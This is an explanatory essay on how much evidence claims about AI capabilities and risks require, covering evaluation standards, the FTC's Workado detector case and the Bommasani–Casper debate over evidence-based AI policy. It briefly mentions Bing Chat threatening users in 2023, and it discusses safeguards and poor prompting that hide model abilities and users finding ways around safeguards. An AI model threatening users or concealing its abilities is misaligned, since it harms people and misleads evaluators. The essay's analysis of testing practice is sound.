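Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to testing their most capable models for severe risks. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence but sets no rules. It warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

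| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring what Matters* | Checklist for designing benchmarks | Researchers' recommendation, November 2025 |
| STREAM, version 1 | Reports on chemical and biological tests | Voluntary standard, August 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026; comments closed on March 31 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published in February 2026 |
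| NIST SP 2400-801 | How much AI increases what people can do | Draft of November 2026; comments open until February 22, 2027 |
| Network guidance | Automated tests | Published in July 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Risks of general-purpose models | Published in July 2025; voluntary to sign |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Evidence on capabilities and risks | Published in February 2026; sets no rules |

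None of these documents requires people to disclose anything when they make a claim in a speech or a post. Official tests can be just as hard to check. On August 3, 2026, the White House said that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. Security may justify keeping some test questions secret, but a legislator who hears that a model "passed" cannot know what the test measured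 unless the government at least describes it.

### The 98 percent detector

Advertisers in the United States have a legal duty not to make false, misleading or unsupported claims, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break it. In April 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised that its detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (Federal Register, 2025).

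Workado said that it developed its AI detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, because it was trained only for that. It also alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%. Random guessing would average 50% on a test where half of the texts are AI-written.

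The case was settled, so no court tested these allegations, but the gap they describe is common. Even if the 98% figure had been correct for academic essays, Workado would have needed results on fresh blog posts, news articles and letters to make the same claim about those. A teacher or an editor would also need to know how often the detector flags honest writers' work as AI-written and how often it misses AI-written text, because the two errors do different kinds of harm.

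The FTC says its final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The timing matters because a company that looks for support only after someone complains can pick whichever test turns out well. The law is less clear about how good the evidence has to be. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says standards for AI claims are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

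### Should a warning need as much evidence as a sales pitch?

Requiring strong evidence for sales claims is easy to defend because the seller has the system, can test it before advertising it, and profits if people believe the claim. A buyer who waits for better evidence usually loses only some time.

Warnings are different because waiting may allow the harm. A system also doesn't need a new idea to be dangerous. An AI that gathers the steps of a known attack from ten manuals and adapts them to one water plant has only recombined published material, but the attack could still put the plant out of action. For a warning, the useful comparison is between what people can do with the system and what they could already do without it. Researchers measure this difference with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others use existing tools such as internet search.

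Selection effects also work differently here. One success in 41 runs is poor evidence that the invented company's system is good at finding flaws, and an engineer would find it tiresome to use. But an attacker can run the system repeatedly and discard the failures, just as someone who posts screenshots does. If each run has an independent 1 in 41 chance of success, 100 runs have a better than 90% chance of producing at least one. A single success is too little to establish that rate, especially as the system had a hint, but it is enough to justify measuring the rate.

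Weak evidence can also lead to expensive mistakes. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that attackers will use such a system to cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million, so it is worth spending $2 million on repairs that would prevent the attack, but not worth banning AI security tools if the ban would cost $300 million, mostly by depriving defenders of them. The legislator should also expect 19 out of 20 such warnings to be false alarms. Funding repairs after all 20 would cost $40 million and prevent one disaster on average, while 20 bans would cost $6 billion to do the same. The 5% estimate is a guess, and people with an interest in the outcome will push it up or down. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to act on a correct warning.

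A well-known exchange on this question followed the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They called for more research into what AI adds to existing risks, more transparency from developers, and early warning systems. They also wanted a blueprint that would set out in advance how policy should respond to possible developments, such as a specific new capability.

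Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased, so a rule of waiting for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted.

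Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating two types of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

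The two groups are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard only for highly committal policy, and they had already suggested that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. The groups disagree most clearly about when to start. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more rigorous studies to establish which models a rule should cover, because they saw no solid evidence for the training-computation thresholds in existing laws. Casper and colleagues agree that such thresholds are crude but think they are good enough for deciding who has to fill in a form, since the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork.

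Casper and colleagues are right about registration, which costs little and which a government can easily repeal. Their argument is weaker for their whole list. An independent risk assessment takes far more time and money than a form, and their main evidence that the burden is light is that large developers have already promised to do much of this, which is little evidence about small developers. They also criticize Bommasani's group because five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the article's argument is wrong.

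Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a middle position in 2024. Experts, companies and governments would agree in advance on "tripwires", which are capabilities that trigger specific restrictions once somebody demonstrates them. This approach resembles the blueprint Bommasani and colleagues wanted, and makes it harder to raise or lower the standard after seeing the result. It works only if the parties also define what counts as a demonstration. Otherwise, a company could dismiss a verified attack as a single case, and an activist could treat a screenshot as proof of a general ability.

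A reasonable rule is that the more burdensome a response is, and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be. One verified result is enough to justify further tests, a reporting requirement or a fix for a particular flaw. A ban or a large public contract should normally require results on new cases and a comparison with existing tools. The exception is when the effects of waiting would be hard to undo. For example, a developer cannot take back a model's parameters once it has released them for download, so a credible warning may justify postponing the release while testers investigate.

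### Claims that an AI cannot do something

Saying that a model "only recombines" is also a claim about ability, and it needs the same kinds of evidence. A screenshot of a mistake shows that one model failed once. A claim about a failure rate needs results from many tasks, and a claim of general inability needs results from several kinds of task and a serious attempt to help the model succeed.

Poor prompts can hide an ability, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that safeguards can too, by making the model refuse. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the best scores came from repeated trials, on outputs the models were unlikely to give. The models could do the tasks but usually did not, so a single attempt per task would probably have missed this ability.

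A model that fails all 20 independent trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success. A 1% success rate may not matter to a buyer who wants a reliable tool, but it should matter to someone worried about attackers.

AI companies also claim that their models can't do certain things, such as give meaningful help with a biological weapon. These claims deserve the same scrutiny as claims of ability, because the company wants to release the model and a mistake could cause great harm. Testing only with the safeguards on is not enough, since users may later find a way around them.

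The critic should also name in advance a change that would make the system fail. A critic who thinks the invented company's system only matches code against published memory errors should predict that it will miss new errors that look different. The nine errors it found would be evidence against this view if the laboratory had made sure they did not resemble published cases.

Claims of inability go out of date especially fast, so they need a date and a model name. In August 2026, Guo wrote that selected frontier systems scored roughly 90–93% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses fixed puzzles, but only about 8 to 30 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. He added that the exact values depended on the setup and that his point was the contrast. In September, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3. Because Guo dated his figures, readers can tell that they describe systems from before that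 result. The claim "AI cannot handle unfamiliar games", with no date or model name, would have been wrong within weeks, and readers could not have told which systems it had been true of.
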